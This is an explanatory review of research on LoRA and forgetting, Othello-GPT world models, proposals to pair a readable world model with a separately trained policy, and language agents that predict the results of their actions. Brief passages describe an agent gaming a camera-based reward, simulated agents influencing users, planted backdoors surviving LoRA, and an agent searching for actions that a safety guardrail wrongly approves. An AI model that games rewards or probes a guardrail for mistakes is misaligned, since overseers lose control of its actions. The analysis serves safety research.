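Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better, but many of their tasks are easy for modern language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on harder tasks by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they used continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of text, and instruction fine-tuning on 73 to 103 million tokens of questions and answers for up to 16 passes. They tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

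The new skill was writing short Python programs or solving school maths problems. The researchers measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three tests of common sense and science, so a higher average means the model retained more.

| Training | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA rank 256 | Old skills, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
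| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the old-skill scores don't always come from the same stage of training. Even so, it is fairly clear that LoRA retained much more of the old skills after training on code, but hardly any more after training on maths. Lower ranks learned less. On the code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

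A model that has learned less would be expected to forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the new task equally well. On code instructions, adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and forgot less. They also forgot less than models trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning. On maths instructions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

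Biderman and colleagues also found that, in continued pretraining on code, the update from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. This difference might explain why LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning, but the high rank doesn't prove that the task needs it, because adding small random noise to a weight matrix also produces a high-rank change.

### Intruder dimensions

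Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether the two methods reach the same solution when they perform equally well. They broke each weight matrix into its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input direction, vᵢ, to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. An intruder dimension is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The original directions span the whole space, so a new one cannot be at right angles to all of them. But in 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly across them has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each.

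Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, LoRA models contained intruders at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. One likely reason is that LoRA concentrates its update in fewer directions. If two updates have the same overall size, but one is spread evenly over 8 directions and the other over 2,000, each direction in the first is √(2000/8), or about 16 times, as strong as each in the second. It is therefore much more likely to match the strength of the pretrained directions.

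Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the number of intruder dimensions rose with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.971 in the small model RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. To test whether intruders caused the forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a model fine-tuned for maths, reducing its strength to 30% of the original removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting instead. This is good evidence that intruders cause much of the forgetting.

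LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments, but at high learning rates it developed many intruder dimensions and forgot more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter-type methods and found a similar exception. LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings, but most in a small-capacity Qwen setting where the chosen learning rate was unusually high.

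Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use the pretrained weights to predict roughly how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in a given layer. Across 18 adapters, their estimate was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. When they held the size of the update constant, the forgetting still came from the layers that crossed the threshold. Keeping updates within limits derived from the thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task.

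### Training on one task after another

To test repeated adaptation of the same model, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, with the lowest-rank adapters doing worst.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. However, full fine-tuning still finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5% for LoRA, so it must have learned much more during training.

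The two experiments differ in their tasks and in how they measure forgetting. Shuttleworth's team retrained the classification head for the task before each test, so their scores reflect whether the features were still useful. A drop in BERT's scores could instead come from a head that no longer suited the changed features. Developers can't draw a general rule for sequential training from either result.

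Even a single round of LoRA can cause substantial forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA caused a large drop in performance on the model's original domains, and recovered about 4 percentage points by penalising changes that mattered for data representing those domains. However, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) notes that LoRA often preserves behaviour that an attacker planted in the model, which full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite.

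### When adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching separately for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that two requirements were met.

The adapters had to cover all the layers, especially the feedforward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feedforward matrices alone, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices, and many developers followed them.

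The dataset also had to fit within the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cites estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that text contains about 1 bit per token that a language model cannot already predict. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could store perhaps 1.4 billion bits. If Llama-2-7B is similar, the 20 billion tokens of code that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining would far exceed that capacity, while their 73 million tokens of code instructions would fit easily. However, a rank-64 adapter should have had room for those instructions too, yet it fell well short of full fine-tuning, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

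The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would distort the comparison, as it did for frozen GPT-2 on images. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, where each training step averages over many examples, and raising the rank did not help.

A rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Marking an answer right or wrong supplies at most about one bit of information. One of the maths experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the same model has 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned, but not what they forgot.

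### Parameters that stay put without being frozen

Reinforcement learning can leave most parameters unchanged even when the developer freezes none of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters had stayed the same, to within 0.00001. Only 6% to 15% stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers.

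Such an update is sparse, which is different from low-rank. A 4096 by 4096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.98% zeros, but it has full rank. A LoRA update typically changes nearly every entry but has a rank of about 8. The updates Mukherjee and colleagues measured had over 99% of the maximum possible rank.

They then went back to the starting model and trained only the parameters that had changed the first time, freezing the rest. The resulting model was almost identical to the fully trained one and scored slightly higher on a set of maths problems, at 72.2% against 69.8%. Freezing the other parameters did no harm, but they had to complete a full training run first to find out which ones to freeze.

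Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated the training with 32-bit numbers. The model performed equally well, and all the sparsity disappeared. The published models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a step must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, so a single step with the Adam optimiser is about 26 times too small. Many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up until the rounded value changes.

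Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding amplifies reinforcement learning's tendency to avoid the weights that carry a pretrained matrix's main directions. The training data also matter. Mukherjee and colleagues got 91.2% sparsity from supervised training on correct answers that the model had generated, and only about 7% from a preference-training method on unfamiliar data. These parameters were free to move, and a different learning rate or number format could change them, so a developer who needs them to stay fixed has to freeze them.

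### What best predicts forgetting

Three obvious candidates are the number of trained parameters, the size of the weight change and the shift in the model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the last two directly. They measured the output shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σᵧ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The measure is large when training makes the original model's likely answers rare.

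Equally accurate models can differ in their output distributions. In an invented example, a task accepts any even digit, and the original model answers "2" 60% of the time, "4" 20% and "3" 20%. One method reduces "3" to 1% and keeps "2" and "4" in their old proportions, giving a KL divergence of 0.43. Another trains on labels that are always "4" and ends with 1% on "2", 98% on "4" and 1% on "3", giving a KL divergence of 2.74. Both resulting models are 99% accurate. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first kind of solution because it reweights answers the model already gives.

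For a task like this one, Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on pictures of clothing and digits, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Output shift, KL as defined above | 0.96 |
| Output shift, KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
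| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Supervised training on labels computed to give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the outputs a model learns matter more than the training algorithm. In language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on maths, science questions or tool use, the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker but still strong, with an R² of 0.71.

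The number of trained parameters alone is a poor predictor of forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that raising LoRA's rank increased forgetting, but Shuttleworth and colleagues got very different amounts of forgetting at the same rank by changing α or the learning rate. There is some theoretical support for using the size of the update as a predictor. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) found that, in a simplified model, forgetting begins abruptly as the update grows and also depends on the network's depth. But experiments by Xie and Alanwar suggest that two updates of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they create intruder dimensions.

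Output shift is therefore the best single predictor so far, and a developer can measure it without data from the old tasks. But Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they haven't tested the relationship on the largest models. An average over new-task prompts could also miss a change that affects only rare inputs, such as harmful requests. Output shift is useful as a warning during training, but it can't replace testing the old abilities.

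### Many adapters on one backbone

Adapters let one model serve many uses with little extra storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 fully fine-tuned copies. One server can also hold many unmerged adapters and process requests for different ones in the same batch, which is difficult if the adapters have been merged into the model's weights.

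Combining adapters is riskier than switching between them, because each adapter was trained with the rest of the network unchanged. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1 in each of two layers, and the right answer is double the input. One adapter learns to double the first layer's output, and another, trained separately, learns to double the second's. Either adapter works alone, but with both active the network multiplies the input by 4 instead of 2.

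*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of methods for mixing several adapters to help a model handle new tasks, so adapters can be combined with some care. But Shuttleworth and colleagues favour keeping them separate, based on their sequential experiments. Sparse updates from reinforcement learning aren't obviously easier to combine. Mukherjee and colleagues found that different runs change many of the same parameters, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates don't share common directions the way supervised ones do.

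Moving an adapter to another base model is harder still. The matrices must have the same dimensions, but that isn't enough. If someone reorders the units in a hidden layer and rearranges the weights on both sides to match, the network still computes the same function, but an adapter trained on the original would read the wrong features and add its corrections in the wrong places. Nothing makes two separately pretrained models arrange their features alike. A new version of the same model may keep enough of the old arrangement for an adapter to partly work, but the developer would have to test it. Anyone who expects to replace the base model should keep each adapter's training data in case the adapter has to be retrained.

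## Keeping a world model and training a new policy on it

Some AI safety researchers want to divide an AI system into a world model that people can read and a policy that developers train separately on top of it. A small version of the idea came up in discussions of Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts Othello moves. Larger proposals use the same division to make powerful systems safer. They assume that developers can separate knowledge of the world from goals, that people can read this knowledge, and that it stays accurate when a new policy uses it.

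### How researchers found the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. One move can flip discs far away, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes a fair amount of computation.

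Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. The model received each move as one of 60 tokens, one per playable square, and was never given the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version. Training without the random games that began with one of the four possible opening moves raised the first error rate only to 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the low rate.

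The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The table gives the lowest error across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the move list. To check whether the network itself used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations of the version trained on random games until the probe's output changed for one square. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It did equally well on boards that no legal game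 could reach.

The linear probes failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and not as black or white. Write m = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product

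c = m · t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t can recover this. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to (0, 0), and so do the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any linear score therefore has the same total over the black cases as over the white ones, so it can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty were 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for probes that used black, white or empty. They could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as many as the more complicated edits left.

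### Good play and a harder-to-read board

Nanda remarked in his post that the version trained on championship games "seems to have a much worse world model". Its error rate of 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games, supports this observation but doesn't show that good play was the cause. The random dataset was nearly 180 times larger, and the championship model had learned the rules less well. The championship model was also trained to imitate strong players, with no reward for winning, so we can learn little from it about what a policy trained to win would represent.

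*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a chess network of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. It predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board state from it. Chess is a different game, but this result makes lack of data a likelier explanation than purposeful play for the championship model's poor board representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features across seven language models that they trained on Othello.

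### The proposal to freeze the board

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested first training a network on legal moves, so that it develops a good board representation, then freezing those layers, adding new ones and training only the new layers to play well. The commenter hoped this would force the strong player to include a readable world model, and perhaps make its strategy easier to interpret.

One reply warned that the finished player might not use the board faithfully if simpler rules of thumb worked better. Another argued that a policy needs to represent only what helps it win, and imagined a version of Othello with a "win" button on the first turn. The best policy would press the button and need no model of the rest of the game. Supplying a full board, through frozen layers or as an input, does not make the policy use all of it.

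Another commenter objected that this describes perfect policies, while developers usually stop training well before perfection. Two networks can also play identically even if only one uses a world model, so whether a trained policy uses one depends on which solution training tends to find when it starts from a particular frozen network. The person who gave the button example accepted that large general models would probably keep much of their world knowledge, but expected small, specialised models distilled from them to lose more of it.

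Because the new layers come after the frozen ones, training them cannot erase the frozen layers' representation of the board, and a probe fitted before this training can still decode it. But the new layers may make little use of that representation.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let b be a frozen board feature, and let h be a shortcut, such as whether a certain move occurred early in the game. Both are +1 or −1, and in the training games they always agree with each other and with the right answer. Suppose the activations carry h three times as strongly as b. The new layer computes

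score = w₁·b + w₂·3h

Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training games exactly. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, so the score is 0.1b + 0.9h. If a new game has b = 1 and h = −1, the score is −0.8 and the player follows the shortcut, even though a probe would still recover b perfectly.

Even the original network seems to use other computations alongside its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit.

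The button example probably exaggerates the problem for Othello, because every disc counts towards the final result and a strong player therefore has reason to use much of the board. Li and colleagues estimated how much each square contributed to a prediction by editing that square. In the positions they show, the model trained on random games depended mainly on the squares that made a move legal, while the one trained on championship games also depended on many others.

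A developer trying the proposal would probably attach the new layers partway through the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves. Nanda found that the board was complete by layer 4, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reads it after layer 5. Later layers may be less reusable. *MetaOthello* (2026) converts activations from one variant of the game to another with a single rotation, but the rotation fits the later layers less well.

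A stricter design would give the new policy only the decoded board and whose turn it is. The best move in Othello depends only on these, so the policy would lose no relevant information, and it could not use shortcuts based on the game's history. It could still use only a few squares, or use all of them in a way nobody understands. Researchers could test this by editing the board inside the finished player and checking whether its moves are good for the altered position. They could then compare it with a player whose layers were all trained together. The commenters had no such experiment to settle their disagreement.

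### World models designed to stand alone

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar division for much more powerful systems. His earlier plan was to train an advanced AI system, learn to interpret its world model, and build a different agent on it. The plan addresses a common problem in specifying goals. People care about abstract things, such as whether a room is tidy, but training signals often depend on things that are easier to measure, such as camera pixels, so an agent could score well by blocking the camera. If developers could find the concept of a tidy room in the world model, they could train the new agent on that concept instead.

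A commenter on the plan described a stricter version in which the new policy learns about the world only through simulations in a model that people understand. This resembles giving the Othello player only the decoded board.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), a series of posts, Ruthenis proposes building a world model with no policy attached. People would use it to learn things such as how to align AI systems or enhance human intelligence. The opening post, *Research Agenda*, proposes finding this model by compressing a large and varied dataset into the shortest description in a language people can read, such as Python. If ten documents share a 1,000-character passage, a good compressor stores the passage once and adds ten short references to it. Ruthenis expects repeated structure in the world to produce a hierarchy of concepts in much the same way.

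He divides the work into learning abstractions from suitable data, recognising known abstractions when they appear in a new form, and finding suitable data automatically. He considers the theory of the first part well developed, but he has not yet formalised the second and has only preliminary ideas for the third. The world model that the plan would use therefore does not exist yet.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a related separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would contain a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both components would express uncertainty explicitly and would not pursue goals in the world. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI agent's proposed action would cause harm.

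### Can knowledge be separated from goals?

In theory, the separation is simple. A planner that has a world model p and a measure of value u chooses the action

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ p(o | h, a) · u(o)

where h is the history so far and o ranges over the possible outcomes. Changing u can change the chosen action without any change to p. Suppose a world model predicts that one way of running a dam produces 100 units of power with a 2% chance of a flood, and another produces 70 units with a 0.1% chance. A planner that values only power picks the first. One that counts a flood as a loss of 5,000 units gives them values of 0 and 65, and picks the second.

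A commenter objected to Ruthenis's earlier plan on these grounds, arguing that two agents with the same concepts could have very different purposes, so understanding the world model could not be enough for safety. Ruthenis replied that he was not claiming a humanlike world model would produce good goals. Knowing what a paperclip is does not make an agent want to produce paperclips. The new agent's developers would use the concepts to specify what it should care about. This answers the objection as stated, and the plan needs knowledge and goals to be separate. But someone still has to choose the right concepts and train the agent to pursue them.

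It is less clear that a model can acquire the knowledge without having goals. In the discussion of *Research Agenda*, one commenter argued that there are endless facts to learn, and that a system needs goals to decide which ones deserve attention. Ruthenis replied that developers could choose the training data, and that a good world model could work out specific ideas when someone asks for them. A human operator could supply the purpose. The Othello work gives this reply some support, since researchers chose the games and the network learned the board without being trained to win. However, random games don't show which moves are good, so the choice of data also limits what a later policy can reuse.

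Another objection is that a model that predicts people must predict their choices, so it may contain something like their policies even if it has none of its own. Commenters worried that a simulated agent might try to influence the people using the model. Ruthenis proposed leaving agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology or physics. He also expected a sufficiently accurate world model to confine any agents it simulates. His critic replied that agents affect almost all of our observations, so leaving them out could make the model very unreliable. The Othello experiments cannot resolve this disagreement, because the network predicts moves in a game whose rules contain no such agents.

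A world model with no goals can still become part of an agent if someone adds a planner like the one above. Ruthenis acknowledged that powerful compression methods could be misused in this way, and suggested sharing them only with trusted people. Keeping the model separate from a planner would then depend on secrecy as well as on the system's design.

### Can people read it?

The evidence for readability is strongest in Othello, where a program can calculate the state of every square, providing correct labels for training a probe. Even there, researchers first looked for black and white pieces and missed the simpler representation. Outside games, they often don't know which concepts to look for and lack reliable labels for them.

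Othello-GPT may also be unusually easy to read. Nanda thinks it probably has more parameters than it needs, while language models have too few for their much broader task. Ruthenis expects different systems to learn similar concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world, but he also points to contrary evidence. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered prompts about the tower consistently with the change but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. The model apparently did not keep its facts about Rome in one place that researchers could read or edit.

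Ruthenis's 2025 plan avoids some of these difficulties by aiming for a symbolic world model from the start. One commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg showing that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex model can still be readable if people can study its parts separately, as they do with Wikipedia. That is a fair answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that anyone can find such a model. Another commenter thought the plan would require a major breakthrough in program induction, the automatic construction of programs from examples, and did not see how Ruthenis would achieve it.

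### Does it stay accurate under a new policy?

The Othello experiments give only limited evidence for this premise. When Li and colleagues edited the network to represent impossible boards, it still predicted the right moves. This shows that the later layers can use an unfamiliar board, but not that the earlier layers can compute the board correctly from unfamiliar games. The test with one opening removed is more relevant because it included new sequences of moves. However, different sequences can lead to the same board, and those games still came from random play. A strong policy would visit a different mix of positions, so its developers would need to measure the probe's accuracy again on the games it plays.

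The physical world is a harder case, as the growing errors of the frozen tabletop-curling model showed.

This matters for Bengio's guardrail, because an agent could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose it approves 1% of harmful actions by mistake. An agent that proposes one harmful action has a 1% chance of getting it through. If the agent tries 200 different ones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

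1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Bengio's team want the system to express uncertainty, partly so that it avoids overconfident predictions. This could help if the guardrail also blocks actions it is unsure about, but their paper proposes this design without testing it against an agent that searches for mistakes. If the guardrail's parameters are frozen, an agent that finds one mistake can keep using it until someone corrects it.

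## Language models that act and also predict the results of actions

Language agents are a practical way to test whether a world model stays accurate under a new policy, because their actions and the results are both text. In one recent experiment, a frozen world model became worse than chance at ranking a changing policy's proposals, and adding some real results to its prompt largely prevented this. There is much less evidence about how training a model to act affects its predictions when it uses the same weights for both.

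### One step with lookahead

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for red running shoes in size 10 for under $50, and the agent has a page of search results in front of it. It proposes three actions. For each one, the world model predicts the next page, and a scorer rates that page from 1 to 10. The details here are invented:

| Proposed action | Predicted next page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first shoe | Red, $45, size 10 in stock | 9 |
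| Open the second shoe | Red, $62, size 10 in stock | 3 |
| Search again with more detail | A new list of shoes | 5 |

The agent opens the first shoe's page. The real page replaces the prediction, and the cycle starts again. If the real page offers only sizes 7 to 9, the agent has wasted a step and can go back. A wrong prediction about a payment button would do more harm.

*How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop with five proposals per step. A frozen language model proposes the actions, a world model predicts the resulting pages, and the frozen model scores them.

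### One model, shared parts or separate models

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that predict text, distinguishes three arrangements by how tightly they bind the world model to the policy.

| Arrangement | Where a prediction error can travel | What a developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | Into the choice of action and, during training, into the weights both roles use | The whole model |
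| Shared backbone with an adapter or prompt for each role | Into the choice of action, and into the backbone if it is trainable | The backbone, with either adapter or prompt |
| Separate models | Into the choice of action, and into the policy's weights if it trains on predictions | Either model, if its partner can read the same format |

A single model that serves as both policy and world model needs no translation between the two roles and is cheaper to deploy. But the two training objectives compete for the same capacity, often without anyone noticing. Separate models can grow independently, and one world model can serve many policies, but each policy must work with the world model's output. If a policy is designed for full product pages and receives a one-line summary, details such as the shoe size may be missing. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that such mismatches can degrade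 results silently.

A developer who hopes to keep the world model needs to know how the policy and the predictor share a backbone. If the backbone is frozen and each role has its own adapter, training the policy's adapter cannot change the predictor's answer to a given input. But if the roles differ only in their prompts and the weights are trainable, every update to the policy may also change the predictor.

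An early system by Hao and colleagues (2023) used one frozen language model both to choose actions and to predict their results. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, it combined the model with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations of promising action sequences. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a 33-billion-parameter model used this way outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Because no weights changed, training for one role could not worsen the model's performance in the other. However, the search relied partly on the model's own confidence and self-evaluation, so the same error about a block could affect both a prediction and the check on it.

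### Why accurate predictions may not help the agent

A test set and an agent's success measure different things:

test accuracy = E₍ₕ,ₐ₎∼D [ the prediction for (h, a) is correct ]

chosen action = argmaxₐ score(the prediction for (h, a))

Here D is a fixed collection of recorded histories and actions, but the agent's success depends on which of its own proposals scores highest. A world model could reproduce 99% of a shoe's product page and still lead the agent to the wrong shoe by getting only the size wrong. If another model garbled the layout and customer reviews but got the price and size right, the agent would choose well.

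Li and colleagues point out that in WebShop, a simulated online shop, a predicted page can closely resemble the real one but lack the product the agent is looking for. One remedy, called BehR, rewards the world model by comparing how likely a frozen policy is to take the recorded next action after the predicted page and after the real page. Training with BehR made predictions more consistent with the real environment over whole tasks, while accuracy on single steps stayed about the same.

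The experiments by Ashok and colleagues show how far the two measurements can diverge. They kept the policy frozen and varied the world model. One version was a language model fine-tuned on recorded transitions. Another left the model's weights unchanged, retrieved the five most similar past transitions, and put them in the prompt. The researchers tested four language models as agents in five environments: ALFWorld's household tasks, TextWorld's text quests, WebShop, a negotiation, and Chameleon, a word game about spotting an impostor.

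The table shows four of the 20 combinations. Each main figure is the agent's reward as a share of what it would earn with perfect predictions, and the figure in parentheses is another language model's 1-to-10 rating of the predictions.

| Environment and agent | No world model | Unadapted model | Fine-tuned model | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Gemma 31B | 0.90 | 0.60 (4.01) | 0.94 (6.43) | 0.92 (5.81) |
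| TextWorld, Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.16 (3.40) | 0.15 (4.04) | 0.11 (4.15) |
| Chameleon, Llama 8B | 0.17 | −0.50 (2.56) | −0.52 (3.54) | 0.33 (3.87) |
| Negotiation, Gemma 31B | 0.96 | 0.96 (4.73) | 0.98 (4.81) | 0.97 (4.87) |

In the TextWorld row, the agent's reward falls as the rating of the world model rises across the three models. In Chameleon, fine-tuning improved the predictions but left the agent performing far worse than with no world model. Poor predictions cut the strong WebShop agent's reward by a third, although unadapted world models slightly helped weaker WebShop agents. The usefulness of a world model therefore depends partly on how good the policy already is.

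Fine-tuning gave the agent more reward than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations. In six of those 15, retrieval's predictions were rated higher. The reward differences in those six were only 0.01 to 0.04, so no single one means much, but a developer who chose by rating alone would have picked the slightly worse method each time. A hybrid of fine-tuning and retrieval did better than every other method in 17 of the 20 combinations. It earned about 77% of the reward available with perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

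The policy's weights never changed, so these results cannot show whether either kind of world model would still work if the policy were trained further. Lookahead changed the agent's actions, and therefore which pages it saw, but that is a smaller change than retraining.

Li and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests agents on what they know about an environment after they have acted in it. As tasks got harder, the agents' success fell sharply while their test scores held fairly steady, so success is a poor guide to what an agent has learned about its surroundings. Some agents with access to a world model use it in fewer than 1% of episodes.

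### Training one model to act and predict

PaW, a co-training method from Lu and colleagues, trains the same weights on both the agent's actions and the observations that follow. Three design choices determine what kind of world model this training produces.

PaW trains prediction only on the transitions where the policy was least certain which action to take. It also replaces the usual loss on each observed token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, with 1 − p. For the model's raw score for the correct token, the sizes of the two slopes are

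usual loss: 1 − p

PaW's loss: p(1 − p)

For a random product code with p = 0.01, the slope is 0.99 under the usual loss and 0.0099 under PaW's, so the code has almost no effect on training with PaW. PaW also skips tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence.

Finally, PaW weights the prediction loss by how badly the agent is doing:

λ = 1 − (average reward) / (maximum reward)

If the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task, λ is 0.8. At 90% it is 0.1.

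Lu and colleagues tested PaW on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and GIGPO. The table gives success rates without and with PaW.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% → 77.9% | 60.6% → 68.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GIGPO | 87.6% → 90.4% | 66.2% → 75.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% → 80.6% | 66.5% → 70.5% |
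| 7 billion parameters, GIGPO | 90.8% → 91.8% | 73.8% → 76.7% |

PaW helped in every case, though usually by less when the agent was already strong. These results measure how well the agent acted after its policy had changed. Lu and colleagues report that the prediction loss does teach the model to predict, but the finished agent may not be a good simulator, because the loss gives little weight to surprising text and has less influence as the agent improves. When every attempt at a task succeeds, λ is zero and only the action loss changes the weights.

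*ECHO* (2026) applies the same idea to terminal agents but keeps the usual loss and trains on the terminal's raw output. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, this training roughly doubled the agent's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. So PaW's special loss isn't essential, although it did better than the usual loss in the comparison by Lu's team.

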